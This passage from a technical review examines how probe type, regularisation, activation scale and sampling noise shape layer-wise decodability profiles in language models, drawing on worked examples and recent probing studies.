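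The penalised probes come close to this behaviour when the penalty is strong. Ridge regression has an exact solution,

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training vectors and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\lambda$ is much larger than anything in $X^\top X$, the solution is nearly $X^\top y / \lambda$. With centred vectors and two equally common labels, this points along the difference of class means. The same holds for logistic regression, so the strength of the penalty moves a probe between two different methods.

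### Why the scale of the activations matters

Suppose the activations at layer 20 are those at layer 5 multiplied by 20. A probe at layer 20 then needs weights only one-twentieth the size to produce the same scores, so its L2 penalty is 400 times smaller. Multiplying the activations by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ by $c^2$. A researcher who uses one value of $\lambda$ for every layer may therefore be fitting something like a difference of class means at layer 5 and an almost unpenalised probe at layer 20.

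Activations grow with depth in some models because each layer adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and Subramani found that the largest values rise gradually to between 30 and 40 in the final layers. A fixed penalty on a probe's weights has less effect where activations are larger, so it can distort a profile in either direction. With few training texts, a strong penalty usually helps, so probes on the late layers, where its effect is weaker, will overfit and the profile will fall too much at the end. With many texts, a strong penalty makes probes on the early layers underfit, and the rise looks steeper than it is.

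In other models, a few entries are enormous, reaching about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B. In models with such outliers, Li and Subramani found that one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance at those depths, compared with hundreds in models like Llama. The penalty applies equally to the weights on all entries, so a probe can change its scores a lot by putting a small weight on the largest entries, which adds little to the penalty, whether or not those entries are related to the feature.

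The usual remedy is to standardise the activations by rescaling each entry separately at every layer, as Choo and colleagues did. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) standardises them to keep a few high-variance entries from dominating the choice of penalty, then chooses $\lambda$ separately for each layer using validation texts. However, standardising also enlarges entries that barely vary and may contain only noise.

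Some researchers instead divide each text's vector by its length. This removes differences in overall scale between layers but doesn't help with outliers. If one entry is 8,000 and the others are around 1, the others shrink to about 0.0001, and even a mild penalty on the classifier's weights then suppresses their contribution.

### Random forests and small neural networks

A random forest doesn't have the scale problem. It takes the majority prediction of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether entry 1,207 is above 0.3. Rescaling an entry only moves the threshold. But because each test uses a single entry, forests do badly on features that are spread over many entries.

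Suppose the two classes differ by one-sixteenth of a standard deviation in each of 4,096 independent entries. A linear probe with the right weights combines these small differences and labels 97.7 per cent of texts correctly. Applying a threshold to one entry labels 51.2 per cent correctly, and a tree that combines ten entries as well as possible would reach 54 per cent. Combining the votes of many trees improves on this, but training must first find useful thresholds. With 1,600 training texts, chance alone makes the class averages of an irrelevant entry differ by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, nearly as much as the real differences. If the same separation were concentrated in one entry, a single threshold would reach 97.7 per cent. A forest's profile can therefore fall merely because later layers spread a feature over more entries.

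A small neural network used as a probe can represent boundaries that a linear probe cannot. In Leung's experiment with negated sentiment, such a network could in principle learn to combine the adjective with "not" at layer 0. Both profiles would then be correct, even though the network's would be flat over the eight layers where the linear probe's rises.

Neural network probes have more weights to learn than linear probes and often do worse in practice. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, which is above this report's size range. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine were the most accurate, the difference of class means did reasonably well, and the neural network was weaker. A wide enough network can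 approximate any linear boundary, so its lower accuracy must come from training. Each dataset had only 500 to 1,736 statements.

### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

The broadest comparison of probe types across layers is Li and Subramani's study of 25 models, about half of them with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took sentences from annotated corpora in six languages and probed the vector of each target word for two features. One is the word's inflection, such as past tense or plural. The other is its identity, or lexeme, which is *walk* for both *walk* and *walked*. They used ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.01$ at every layer and a neural network with 64 hidden units. The ridge probes had these accuracies in English:

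| Feature | Model | Depth 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 0.936 | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.930 |
| Word identity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
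| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.845 | 0.799 | 0.610 | 0.654 | 0.599 |

Inflection stays between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer, and the neural network gives the same flat profile. Even the outliers in Qwen2.5 1.5B have no visible effect. The penalty was probably too small to matter at any layer, since $X^\top X$ sums contributions from all the training words. This is good evidence that the flat profile doesn't depend on which of the two probes is used.

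An earlier version of the study also used random forests, whose accuracy for inflection was between 0.65 and 0.90 and declined with depth. Inflection can be decoded with ridge probes at every layer, so the models probably spread this information over many entries of the activation vector rather than gradually losing it, which is what the forest results alone would suggest.

Word identity becomes harder to decode with depth, though not steadily. In Gemma 2 2B, decodability is lowest at half depth and partly recovers by three-quarters depth, much like the dip in token identity that Rizwan and colleagues found. In Turkish, the average over all tested models falls from 0.95 to 0.25, but that average includes two models with fewer than a billion parameters.

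Li and Subramani say that word identity becomes "increasingly non-linear" in deeper layers. If so, the neural network should recover much of what the ridge probe loses. The network is slightly more accurate at most depths, but at the last layer it does worse than the ridge probe in most of the models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scores 0.568, compared with 0.749 for the ridge probe. A non-linear encoding would not produce this result. The network has to pass all information about a word through 64 hidden units. That is enough for the eight English inflection categories but may be too few for a vocabulary of lexemes, so the network's lower accuracy may have little to do with the layer.

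### The linear separability gap

To compare the two probes, Li and Subramani subtract one from the other and call the result the linear separability gap. The name has had two definitions. In the earlier version of the paper, it was the network's accuracy minus the linear probe's accuracy. For English inflection it was mostly within 0.02 of zero, and for word identity it was between 0.1 and 0.3 in most models. The current version uses selectivity instead of accuracy:

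$$\mathrm{Gap}_\ell = \mathrm{Sel}_\ell^{\text{network}} - \mathrm{Sel}_\ell^{\text{linear}}$$

Under this definition, the average gap is negative for both features. The sign has therefore reversed for word identity, and the gap can be negative even at a layer where the network is the more accurate probe. Li and Subramani conclude that the network's extra capacity mostly captures spurious correlations, but whether that follows depends on what selectivity measures.

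### Control tasks and selectivity

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising. A control task gives each word form an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "walked" might always be class 3 and "tables" always class 5. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones.

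Control accuracy follows from Li and Subramani's figures by subtraction. For the ridge probe in Gemma 2 2B:

| | Depth 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection accuracy | 0.936 | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Control accuracy | 0.805 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.508 | 0.436 |
| Selectivity for inflection | 0.131 | 0.466 | 0.565 | 0.464 | 0.512 |
| Word identity accuracy | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |

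At layer 0, selectivity suggests that the probe's 0.936 accuracy for inflection may come largely from memorising that "walked" is past tense and "tables" is plural. Its control accuracy of 0.805 means that it can memorise an arbitrary label for most words. Testing it on words that never appeared in training would show whether it relies on memorisation for inflection too.

Selectivity is misleading here as a profile of how easily inflection can be read at each depth. It rises from 0.131 to a peak of 0.565 at half depth, while accuracy hardly changes. Nearly all of the rise comes from a drop in control accuracy, which closely follows how well words can be recognised, since the control task requires nothing else. The peak therefore marks the depth where words are hardest to recognise, and inflection is no easier to read there than at neighbouring depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, selectivity likewise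 jumps from 0.041 to 0.516 in the first quarter of the model, while accuracy rises only from 0.912 to 0.971.

Selectivity for word identity has a different problem, because the real task and the control task are almost the same. In both, the probe has to recognise a word form and recall its label, so selectivity would be close to zero even at a layer that encoded word identity perfectly. The low selectivity found everywhere, between −0.003 and 0.146 for the ridge probe in Llama 3.1 8B, is therefore weak evidence for Li and Subramani's inference that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. Their interpretation of the negative gap is also weakened, because a network that recognises words better will do better on both tasks, and its selectivity needn't rise.

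Training has a similar effect. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, accuracy for word identity falls over pretraining while selectivity, which is accuracy minus control accuracy, rises, so control accuracy must fall faster than accuracy. Papers should plot accuracy and control accuracy as separate curves, because selectivity alone doesn't show which of them changed.

Features of whole texts need other controls, since a text normally occurs only once and memorising its label doesn't help a probe classify other texts. *What are They Thinking?* reports two, one with random training labels and one with embeddings from random input tokens. In both, the probe's accuracy on the original test set fell to around 50 per cent at every layer of every model. These results can expose a leak between training and test data, but they don't support the stronger conclusion that the probes aren't learning the concepts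 themselves. A probe trained on random labels has learned nothing about the real ones, so it should score about 50 per cent on a balanced test whatever the real probe relies on.

The same study found that a linear probe on vectors averaged over all tokens decodes ambition with 87 per cent accuracy at layer 0, where the probe is only a bag-of-words classifier. Random labels would bring this probe down to 50 per cent too. With the last token's vector, accuracy at layer 0 is close to chance, so the two pooling methods give profiles of different shapes.

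### Counting the labels a probe needs

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested another way to take a probe's effort into account in 2020. They measure how many bits someone would need to transmit the labels to a person who already has the activation vectors. In one version, the sender divides the texts into blocks and sends the first block's labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. The total, the description length, is

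$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_k(\text{labels of block } k+1)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of texts in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels, $m$ is the number of blocks, and $p_k$ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first $k$ blocks.

This invented example has 1,600 texts and two equally common labels. Each entry is the number of bits per label needed to encode the next block.

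| Labels already sent | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the next block | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Layer 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Layer 20 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With 800 training labels, probes at the two layers are equally accurate, so an ordinary accuracy profile would be flat between them. The description length is 650 bits for layer 10 but 420 for layer 20, because a probe at layer 20 learns the feature from far fewer examples. Encoding the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits. Description length thus measures how much a learner can extract from a limited number of examples at each layer, which is what matters in Pimentel and Cotterell's view. It is most useful when accuracy is close to its ceiling at many layers, but it still depends on the type of probe and the scale of the activations.

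### Same level, same shape or same peak

Two probes can agree on a profile in several ways, and papers that call a result "robust" rarely specify which kind of agreement they found. Probes agree on level if their accuracies are about equal at each layer. They agree on shape if their curves rise, level off and fall over the same layers. Agreement on shape is enough to support the same conclusions about depth, even if one probe scores three points lower at every layer. Agreement on the peak layer can be too strict or too lax a test. On a plateau, the peak may move by ten layers without any real disagreement, while a sharp peak and a gentle hump can have their maximum at the same layer.

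Gao and colleagues' comparison of five methods, on six models and six datasets, helps to separate level from shape, because they report accuracy both averaged over all layers and at the best layer. If two probes differ by the same amount in both, the difference may be only one of level. These are their results in per cent for Qwen2.5 3B on the sentiment of sentences:

| Method | Average over layers | Best layer | Difference |
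|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, penalty chosen per layer | 88.1 | 93.7 | 5.6 |
| xRFM, a non-linear method | 87.8 | 93.4 | 5.6 |
| Logistic regression, fixed penalty | 84.6 | 91.7 | 7.1 |
| GCS, which averages several directions | 83.5 | 92.6 | 9.1 |
| Difference of class means | 78.1 | 91.4 | 13.3 |

The five methods differ in accuracy by at most 2.3 points at the best layer, but by up to ten points when averaged over layers. The difference of class means therefore falls behind mainly away from the peak, and its profile must be considerably steeper somewhere than that of tuned logistic regression. A paper that used only this method could report a sharply localised feature where tuned logistic regression gives a broad plateau. Gao and colleagues applied the difference of class means to raw activations but standardised them for logistic regression, so some of the loss may be due to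 scale.

Over all 36 combinations of model and dataset, choosing the penalty separately for each layer beats a fixed penalty by 3.5 points on average over layers and by 3.1 points at the best layer. So when the activations are standardised, a fixed penalty mainly lowers the whole profile rather than changing its shape. The fixed penalty tested is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, so many published profiles are probably a few points too low.

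The choice of penalty also affects how similar the directions of two probes appear. Gao and colleagues repeatedly trained probes at the same layer on random 80 per cent samples of the texts and measured the cosines between the probes' directions. The median cosine over 18 combinations was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. If probes at two different layers have a cosine of 0.81, the difference in direction may therefore be due only to unstable fitting.

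A non-linear probe is more informative when it outperforms a linear one only at some layers. Over the whole grid, xRFM and tuned logistic regression have nearly identical averages, 81.88 and 81.85 per cent. But on the Cities dataset, which includes statements like the one about Lodz and the Dominican Republic, xRFM's average over layers is 1.2 to 3.5 points higher in all six models, though both probes reach about 99 per cent at the best layer. Whether such a statement is true depends on whether the city and country match, so neither is enough on its own to determine the answer. At some layers, the model may represent both the city and the country but not yet combine them in a linear form, as with negated sentiment. The averages don't show which layers these are.

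Adarsh and colleagues report that four kinds of probe for true and false statements differ in accuracy, but that accuracy peaks in the middle layers across all models and datasets. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that it "often" does. Before concluding that two probes have the same peak, one should check how much accuracy each loses at the other's peak layer. If the loss is within the confidence interval, the results are consistent with a shared peak. Even then, both probes used the same texts, so a chance peak in this sample could appear in both profiles.

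In Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, by contrast, the order in which task categories become decodable changed with the preprocessing. Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on the activations of four instruction-tuned models for 215 prompts from 16 categories. With the default method, which standardises each entry of the activation vectors, some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable earlier than others. The rank correlation with this default ordering was only 0.287 for raw activations and 0.101 when each vector was divided by its length. Two unrelated orderings of 16 categories would often correlate this strongly.

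Bouwens concludes that only a coarse division into early, middle and late categories is safe to report. These correlations cast doubt on that division too. If the categories fell into three groups of roughly equal size, and every category stayed in its group under the new preprocessing, the rank correlation would be around 0.89 even if the order within each group were random. A correlation of 0.101 means that many categories changed groups, unless most started in the same group.

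The instability may come from the small sample rather than the preprocessing. With about 13 prompts per category, the default ordering may be so noisy that any change would reshuffle it. Repeating the default method on a second set of prompts would test this. If the two default orderings also correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, the sample size is the cause, and no choice of preprocessing will make the ordering stable.

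## Telling a real shape from sampling noise

Each point on a layer profile is an estimate from a limited number of test texts, and the small sample in Bouwens's study is an extreme case of this problem.

### The error of a single point

If a probe labels a share $p$ of $n$ independent test texts correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95 per cent of the time, a probe's measured accuracy is within two standard errors of the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of similar texts.

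Choo and colleagues published the accuracy of every layer of Qwen3 8B on their 160 validation requests. At an accuracy of 0.92, the standard error is 0.021, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.88 and 0.96. The table gives the accuracies for the external-source feature in the first 14 layers as numbers of correct answers.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
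|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 160 | 145 | 146 | 147 | 147 | 143 | 147 | 144 | 144 | 145 | 141 | 142 | 148 | 146 | 147 |

On a plot, this profile would appear to fluctuate. The number of requests the probes get right changes at 11 of the 13 steps between layers. Counting increases and decreases alike, the changes add up to 28 requests, or 0.175 in accuracy, although the probe at layer 14 gets only two more requests right than the one at layer 1.

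Noise alone could produce more movement than this. If two layers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ standard errors. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

$$\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{SE} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\mathrm{SE}$$

At an accuracy of 0.92, the formula gives 0.024 per step, or about 0.85 over the 35 steps of the whole profile, while the rise from layer 1 to layer 36 is only 0.0875. For the 13 steps in the table, the formula gives 0.34, about twice the observed movement.

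The observed movement is smaller because the errors aren't independent. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, their probes were trained on the same 1,600 requests, and both probes tend to get oddly worded requests wrong. If the errors of neighbouring layers have a correlation of $r$, the expected movement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With a correlation of 0.73, sampling noise alone would explain all the movement in the table.

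The standard error formula also assumes that the texts are independent. The validation requests come in 20 families of eight that share a scenario, so a probe that gets one request wrong may get others in the same family wrong too. If errors within a family had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would grow from 0.021 to 0.028. The effect seems to be small in this study, though. Llama's three probes are all correct on 94.02 per cent of the test requests. Choo and colleagues give an interval of 92.50 to 95.43 per cent that allows for families, and the simple formula gives 92.5 to 95.6.

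### Comparing two layers on the same texts

Probes at different layers make many of the same errors, so the right comparison counts only the texts on which two probes disagree. The largest step in the table is from 142 correct answers at layer 11 to 148 at layer 12. If the layer-12 probe corrects six of the layer-11 probe's mistakes and makes no new ones, that would be some evidence of a real improvement, because a fair coin lands the same way six times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. But the layer-12 probe might correct all 18 mistakes and make 12 new ones, and chance produces a split at least that uneven 36 per cent of the time. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a plot of accuracy by layer can't distinguish them.

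Six texts is also the smallest difference that can pass this test at the usual 5 per cent level, however large the test set is. With 13 steps to test, a 3 per cent result will sometimes turn up by chance. The rise over the whole depth, from 145 requests right at layer 1 to 159 at layer 36, is much less likely to be noise. Even in the least favourable case, the layer-36 probe corrects 15 of the layer-1 probe's mistakes and makes one new one, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times.

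For whole profiles, researchers can use a paired bootstrap. They draw 160 texts at random, with replacement, from the 160 they have, and score the probes of all layers on the same draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 per cent of the differences in score between two layers form a confidence interval. Drawing separately for each layer would miss the errors that layers share and usually make the interval too wide. If the texts come in families, researchers should draw whole families, as Choo and colleagues do when they compare their probes with other classifiers.

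A bootstrap can't make up for texts that the test set lacks. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call tools, resampled its scenario families 10,000 times to compute an interval for each layer's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. In 3,491 draws only one class appeared, so the score was undefined. This is about the number expected if one family out of ten contained every example of a class. *PRISM* warns that even narrow intervals from the remaining draws are weak evidence that the selected layer is reliable.

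This kind of bootstrap also leaves out variation in training, because the probes stay fixed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers trained probes for Google's commercial models from 100 random starting points, kept the best, and treated the luck of that selection as the main source of uncertainty. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so its starting point hardly matters, but different training texts would still give different weights. To include that variation, researchers have to refit the probes on resampled training texts.

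### Tests of a rising profile

Here are two more invented profiles, in per cent, for a 32-layer model tested on 1,000 texts, with a chance level of 50 and a standard error of about 1.4 points. Profile C rises with some noise. Profile D has two real peaks, at layers 12 and 28.

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile C | 62 | 66 | 65 | 70 | 74 | 73 | 78 | 80 |
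| Profile D | 60 | 70 | 74 | 66 | 68 | 76 | 84 | 78 |

The most common test is Spearman's rank correlation with depth, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the layers. The correlation is 0.95 for C and 0.79 for D. Only about 3 per cent of random orderings of eight layers have a correlation as strong as D's in either direction, so D has a statistically significant upward trend. But D's score falls by eight points between layers 12 and 16, four times the standard error of the difference, so a strong rank correlation does not prove that a profile is monotone.

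A more direct test finds the never-falling curve that fits the scores best, a method called isotonic regression. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) describes it as a least-squares fit whose values may never decrease. For a profile with measured accuracy $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the smallest possible misfit is

$$M = \min_{g} \sum_{\ell} \left(\frac{a_\ell - g_\ell}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2$$

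where $g$ can be any curve that never falls with depth. The solution replaces each stretch that breaks the rule with its average. In C, it replaces 66 and 65 with 65.5, and 74 and 73 with 73.5, which leaves a misfit of 0.5. In D, it has to flatten layers 8 to 20 to 69.5 and the last two layers to 81, and the misfit is 27.

A curve free to take any value at each layer would have no misfit, so these numbers measure how much worse the fit gets when the curve is not allowed to fall. If the true profile were flat and the layers' errors independent, the misfit would exceed 12 only about 5 per cent of the time, and even less often if the true profile were rising. D is clearly not monotone by this test, but C may well be monotone.

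Researchers can also compare a profile's total movement, up and down, with its net rise. Profiles C and D both rise 18 points from the first column to the last, but C moves 22 points and D moves 46. On a flat profile, independent noise would produce about 11 points of movement over seven steps, so noise could easily account for C's four extra points but not D's 28. The measure is crude because two large swings and many small ones can add up to the same total.

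Label permutation tests whether a feature is decodable at all. Researchers shuffle the labels, retrain the probes and repeat this many times to see what profiles look like when there is nothing to decode. With 1,000 texts, these profiles would stay within a few points of 50 per cent. All the scores in C and D are far above that, so the test shows that the feature is decodable at every layer, but it can't tell the two shapes apart.

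### Noise that neighbouring layers share

The usual significance test for a rank correlation treats layers as independent observations, which is a serious problem in deep models. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5 32B, a larger model with 64 layers, for errors in the citations it had generated. For author names, the AUROC dips to 0.892 at layer 8, rises to 0.935 at layer 46 and then declines. For DOIs, the codes that identify publications, it fluctuates narrowly around 0.878. Both profiles have a rank correlation with depth of at least 0.55, with a reported p-value below 0.001. If the errors of neighbouring layers correlated at 0.9, 64 layers would give only as precise an average as three or four independent ones, so the evidence for a trend may be much weaker than reported.

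Noise that is correlated between neighbouring layers can lift several of them together, creating a smooth hump that looks more convincing than jitter. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested a rule for finding the layer where a feature first becomes decodable. The rule picks the start of the first run of three consecutive layers that all score above a threshold set with shuffled labels. On artificial data with 65 stages and a noise correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring stages, the rule placed the start of a weak signal at stage 1, when it actually began at stage 20. Requiring five consecutive stages gave the correct answer, but the 95 per cent interval still ran from stage 0 to stage 22, so this may have been luck.

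Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then checked both rules on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, not text. They shuffled the labels 100 times and used each shuffled set at all 48 layers, which preserves the correlation between layers. The three-layer rule found a start in 12 to 17 per cent of these meaningless profiles, and the five-layer rule in 4 to 7 per cent. If the layers had been independent, the three-layer rule would have found one in less than 1 per cent. They also point out that a weak signal crosses a threshold later than a strong one that starts at the same layer. A feature that seems to appear later than another may therefore just be harder to decode.

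The test for a never-falling profile can also account for correlated noise. Researchers can run a paired bootstrap instead of relying on the limit of 12. Subtracting the original profile from each resampled one leaves noise curves with realistic correlations between layers. They then add each curve to the best never-falling fit and count how often the result has a misfit at least as large as the one they observed.

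### Why the peak layer is unstable

The highest of many noisy scores usually overstates the true accuracy. Suppose all 36 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 0.92. On 160 texts, with errors independent across layers, the best layer would score about 0.965 on average, and it could be any of the 36. If the layers tend to make errors on the same texts, the excess is smaller, but the choice of layer is still arbitrary.

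In Llama 3.1 8B, the peak for the external-source feature at layer 14 depends on a single validation request. The probe there classifies 159 of 160 requests correctly, while the probes at layers 16 to 23 each classify 158 correctly. For the processing feature, layer 7 ties with layer 8. Using a separate test set prevents the choice of layer from biasing the reported accuracy, but it doesn't make that choice any more certain.

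The two peaks alone are therefore poor evidence that the processing feature becomes decodable before the external-source feature. The early layers provide better evidence. At layer 4, the processing probe gets 155 requests right and the external-source probe gets 144. Even if the probes disagree on as many requests as these totals allow, the processing probe is right on 16 of those requests and the external-source probe on five. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than 3 per cent of the time.

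Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, directly measured how often the peak layer changes. The probes used Qwen3 4B's hidden states at the last prompt token to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. The study used 444 programming tasks and only layers 29 to 36, where the AUROC ranged from 0.873 to 0.878. Di Cicco randomly split the tasks into training and test sets 50 times, each time choosing the best layer by cross-validation within the training set.

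| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Layer 30 scored highest more often than any other layer, but in fewer than a third of the splits. Di Cicco calls the neighbouring layers statistically indistinguishable, yet also suggests that the slight decline after layer 30 reflects a shift towards predicting the next token. A decline of 0.005 is weak evidence for that. With 444 tasks, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.88 is about 0.018, although the difference between two layers is less uncertain because they share errors. Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008 for the whole procedure. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 50 splits reuse the same tasks and so don't measure how much the result would change with new ones.

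Layer curves are often this flat near their peak. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which scores layers by a partial correlation, the scores of the best three candidate layers differed by 0.0006 in Mistral 7B and by 0.004 in both Llama 1B and Qwen2.5 3B.

Choosing the best-scoring layer inflates the score more in some studies than in others. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for properties such as a word's last letter. They divided the words into three groups and scored each group at the layer that did best on the other two. Taking the highest score across all layers instead gave a result only 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. They acknowledge that the probes used to choose each group's layer had been trained partly on words from that group. The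 true inflation may therefore be somewhat larger.

Choosing the layer on the test data raised the peak more in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which is about models of brain recordings. The increase was 0.034 on average and as much as 0.191. In nine of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output when the researchers chose the layer on the test data, but did worse when they chose it on validation data.

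A bootstrap can also provide an interval for the peak layer, as in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*. Chen, Quan and colleagues' interval for errors in journal and conference names, where the profile is nearly flat, runs from layer 4 to layer 48 of 64. An interval this wide shows that the peak layer is uncertain, but a narrow interval doesn't always mean the peak is well determined. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that when the best of many candidates is selected, an ordinary bootstrap can give a degenerate interval because the same candidate keeps winning.

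Some profiles have more than one real peak. When Acharya and colleagues probed for a word's last letter, accuracy had a bump at about 10 per cent of the depth in all 16 models and rose again in the second half, so they also analysed the first quarter and the second half of the layers separately. Random variation in training the probes is unlikely to produce the same bump in every model. But the study used the same words for all the models, so a quirk of that word sample could appear in all of them.

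### Scores at the ceiling

In Mistral 7B, the external-source probes get all 160 validation requests right at seven different layers. Choo and colleagues break such ties by choosing the combination of layers whose probes most often get all three features right at once. The standard error formula gives zero at these layers, which greatly understates the uncertainty, because a probe with a true error rate of 1.9 per cent would still get a perfect score on 160 requests about one time in 20.

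*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) reports an extreme case in OpenCoder 1.5B, a code model. Linear probes classified whether a word such as "for" was used as a Python construct or appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment. Median accuracy over 164 constructs was 0.999, against 0.653 in an untrained copy of the model. Wilam concludes that such scores can't be used to rank constructs, layers or training stages. The probes read only one layer, so the conclusion about layers is an extrapolation, but it is surely right when most scores lie between 0.99 and 1.

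The logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, magnifies small differences near the ceiling, so that a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is as large as one from 0.50 to 0.67. Using it can change a conclusion. Acharya and colleagues found that the gap between probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy on last letters shrank as models got larger, with a correlation of −0.81. On the logit scale the correlation was only −0.31 and no longer significant, so they dropped the claim. But the logit scale also magnifies noise, and it can't reveal a peak if the test is too easy for one to show up.

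A harder test can reveal differences between layers that an easier one misses. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studied GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, which are much smaller and older than the models covered here. On one type of text, the probes' AUROC was near 1 at every layer. On a more mixed set, AUROC varied by layer, and the best layer was 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and bias type.

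### Test texts that resemble the training texts

The calculations so far assume that the test texts are a fair sample of the texts of interest. If the test texts share words, topics or templates with the training texts, a larger test set of the same kind will only make a misleading profile look more certain.

In an early version of their experiment, Acharya and colleagues drew their examples from only about 100 words and split them at random, so the same word could appear in both training and test examples. A probe for a word's most frequent letter in Qwen3 8B reached a perfect score of 1.000, peaking at layer 2. When they kept the test words out of training, the score fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 from always guessing the most common answer. With 6,000 words it was 0.845, against 0.256 for guessing. The versions also differed in the number of examples and the choice of layers, but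 memorisation of individual words is by far the most likely reason for the perfect score. If so, the peak at layer 2 is weak evidence of where the model represents letter frequency.

Surface differences between two classes of text can also produce a smooth hump. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark, measured how well probes at each layer could separate sets of texts by surface properties. When the sets came from different periods, accuracy rose steeply to a peak in the middle of the network and then fell, varying by 12.6 to 29.1 points across layers. When the sets were well matched, it varied by only 2.7 to 3.9 points. A hump in the middle layers may therefore be real but unrelated to the feature named on the plot.

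The most demanding test uses texts from a new source. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, collected 6,049 essays by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. They trained several kinds of probe to predict each writer's proficiency, from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced), at every fifth layer of seven models, including the text-embedding versions of Qwen3 4B and 8B. They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large misses more heavily than small ones.

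With a random split, the middle layers did best. When the probes were tested on corpora left out of training one at a time, the score averaged over layers and probe types fell from 0.661 to 0.372 in Qwen3 4B and from 0.643 to 0.352 in Qwen3 8B. A classifier given only the length of the essay, its sentences and its words scored almost as high on the left-out corpora, at 0.336. The layer profiles also lost their clear peak in the middle and rose and fell irregularly.

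Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned the peculiarities of each corpus rather than a general notion of proficiency. This is plausible because the corpora differ so much in level. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are at level A2 or B1, so a probe that recognises the Italian corpus can narrow the level to those two with few errors. The peak in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect where language and topic are easiest to decode.

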